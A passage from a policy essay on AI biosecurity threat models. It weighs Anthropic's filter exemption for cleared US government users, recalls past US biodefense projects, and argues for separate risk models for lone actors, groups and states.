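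A company also has limited power over a government. It can refuse service, close accounts, protect its model weights and tell the authorities what it has seen, but it can't inspect a laboratory or impose sanctions, and its own government may order it to act against its wishes. These limits are the best argument for keeping company safeguards aimed mainly at lone actors. They are a weaker argument for leaving states out of the threat model, because a company that never considers how its product might help a weapons program can't warn anyone able to act.

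### Friendly governments

Most proposals for dealing with state programs assume that the state is an adversary. Anthropic's policy does too, since it lets people with US security clearances use Claude without its biological and chemical filters on classified networks. The exemption has a good reason, because researchers who design vaccines and detectors need to study dangerous organisms. But it gives the freest access to a government that once ran one of the two largest biological weapons programs in history.

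The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and there is no good evidence that it has resumed offensive work. But some of its defensive work has come close to what the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do it. Officials said both projects used harmless materials and were legal. Some arms control specialists doubted that the convention allowed anyone to build such a bomb, and the government had not mentioned the projects in the annual declarations it made under the convention.

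Security clearances can't rule out a weapons program that the government itself has ordered. On an isolated network, the company probably can't watch for suspicious patterns as it does with its other customers.

One remedy would be to keep full records of what cleared users ask and let an independent official, such as an inspector general, examine them. Work on novel agents could require separate approval, and Congress could receive regular reports on it. Governments already oversee other secret activities in similar ways, and none of these measures would prevent vaccine research.

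The strongest reason to set such rules is that other countries may copy what the United States does. If American companies give their own military unfiltered models with no outside supervision, Chinese companies can do the same and cite the precedent. Friendly governments also change. South Africa had useful partners in the West when it began Project Coast, and the United States was helping Iraq against Iran while Iraq was using chemical weapons.

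### The case for separate models

A developer could plan for several kinds of attacker at once, with separate threat models, estimates and tests for lone actors, organised non-state groups and state programs. RAND goes further, with six profiles.

A single combined estimate of risk could be identical for two AI systems that call for different policies. If a new system doubled the risk from lone actors and left the risk from states unchanged, better filters would be a sensible response. If it instead doubled the risk from states, the same filters might block a good deal of medical research and achieve very little, and the money would be better spent on protecting the weights or detecting outbreaks.

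Different organisations also know about different risks. AI companies can run trials with novices and see how their customers behave, so they are well placed to model lone actors. Intelligence agencies know more about secret laboratories and foreign leaders. They could give developers a range for the number of active programs, or describe the kinds of expertise those programs lack, without naming a source or country. Public health agencies have the best data on accidents.

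The models for states and non-state groups would have to share some cases. An insider at a government laboratory acts alone but uses the state's materials, and Islamic State employed an engineer from Saddam Hussein's weapons program. The model for non-state groups would therefore need to cover help from a state or its former scientists, and the model for states would need to cover theft.
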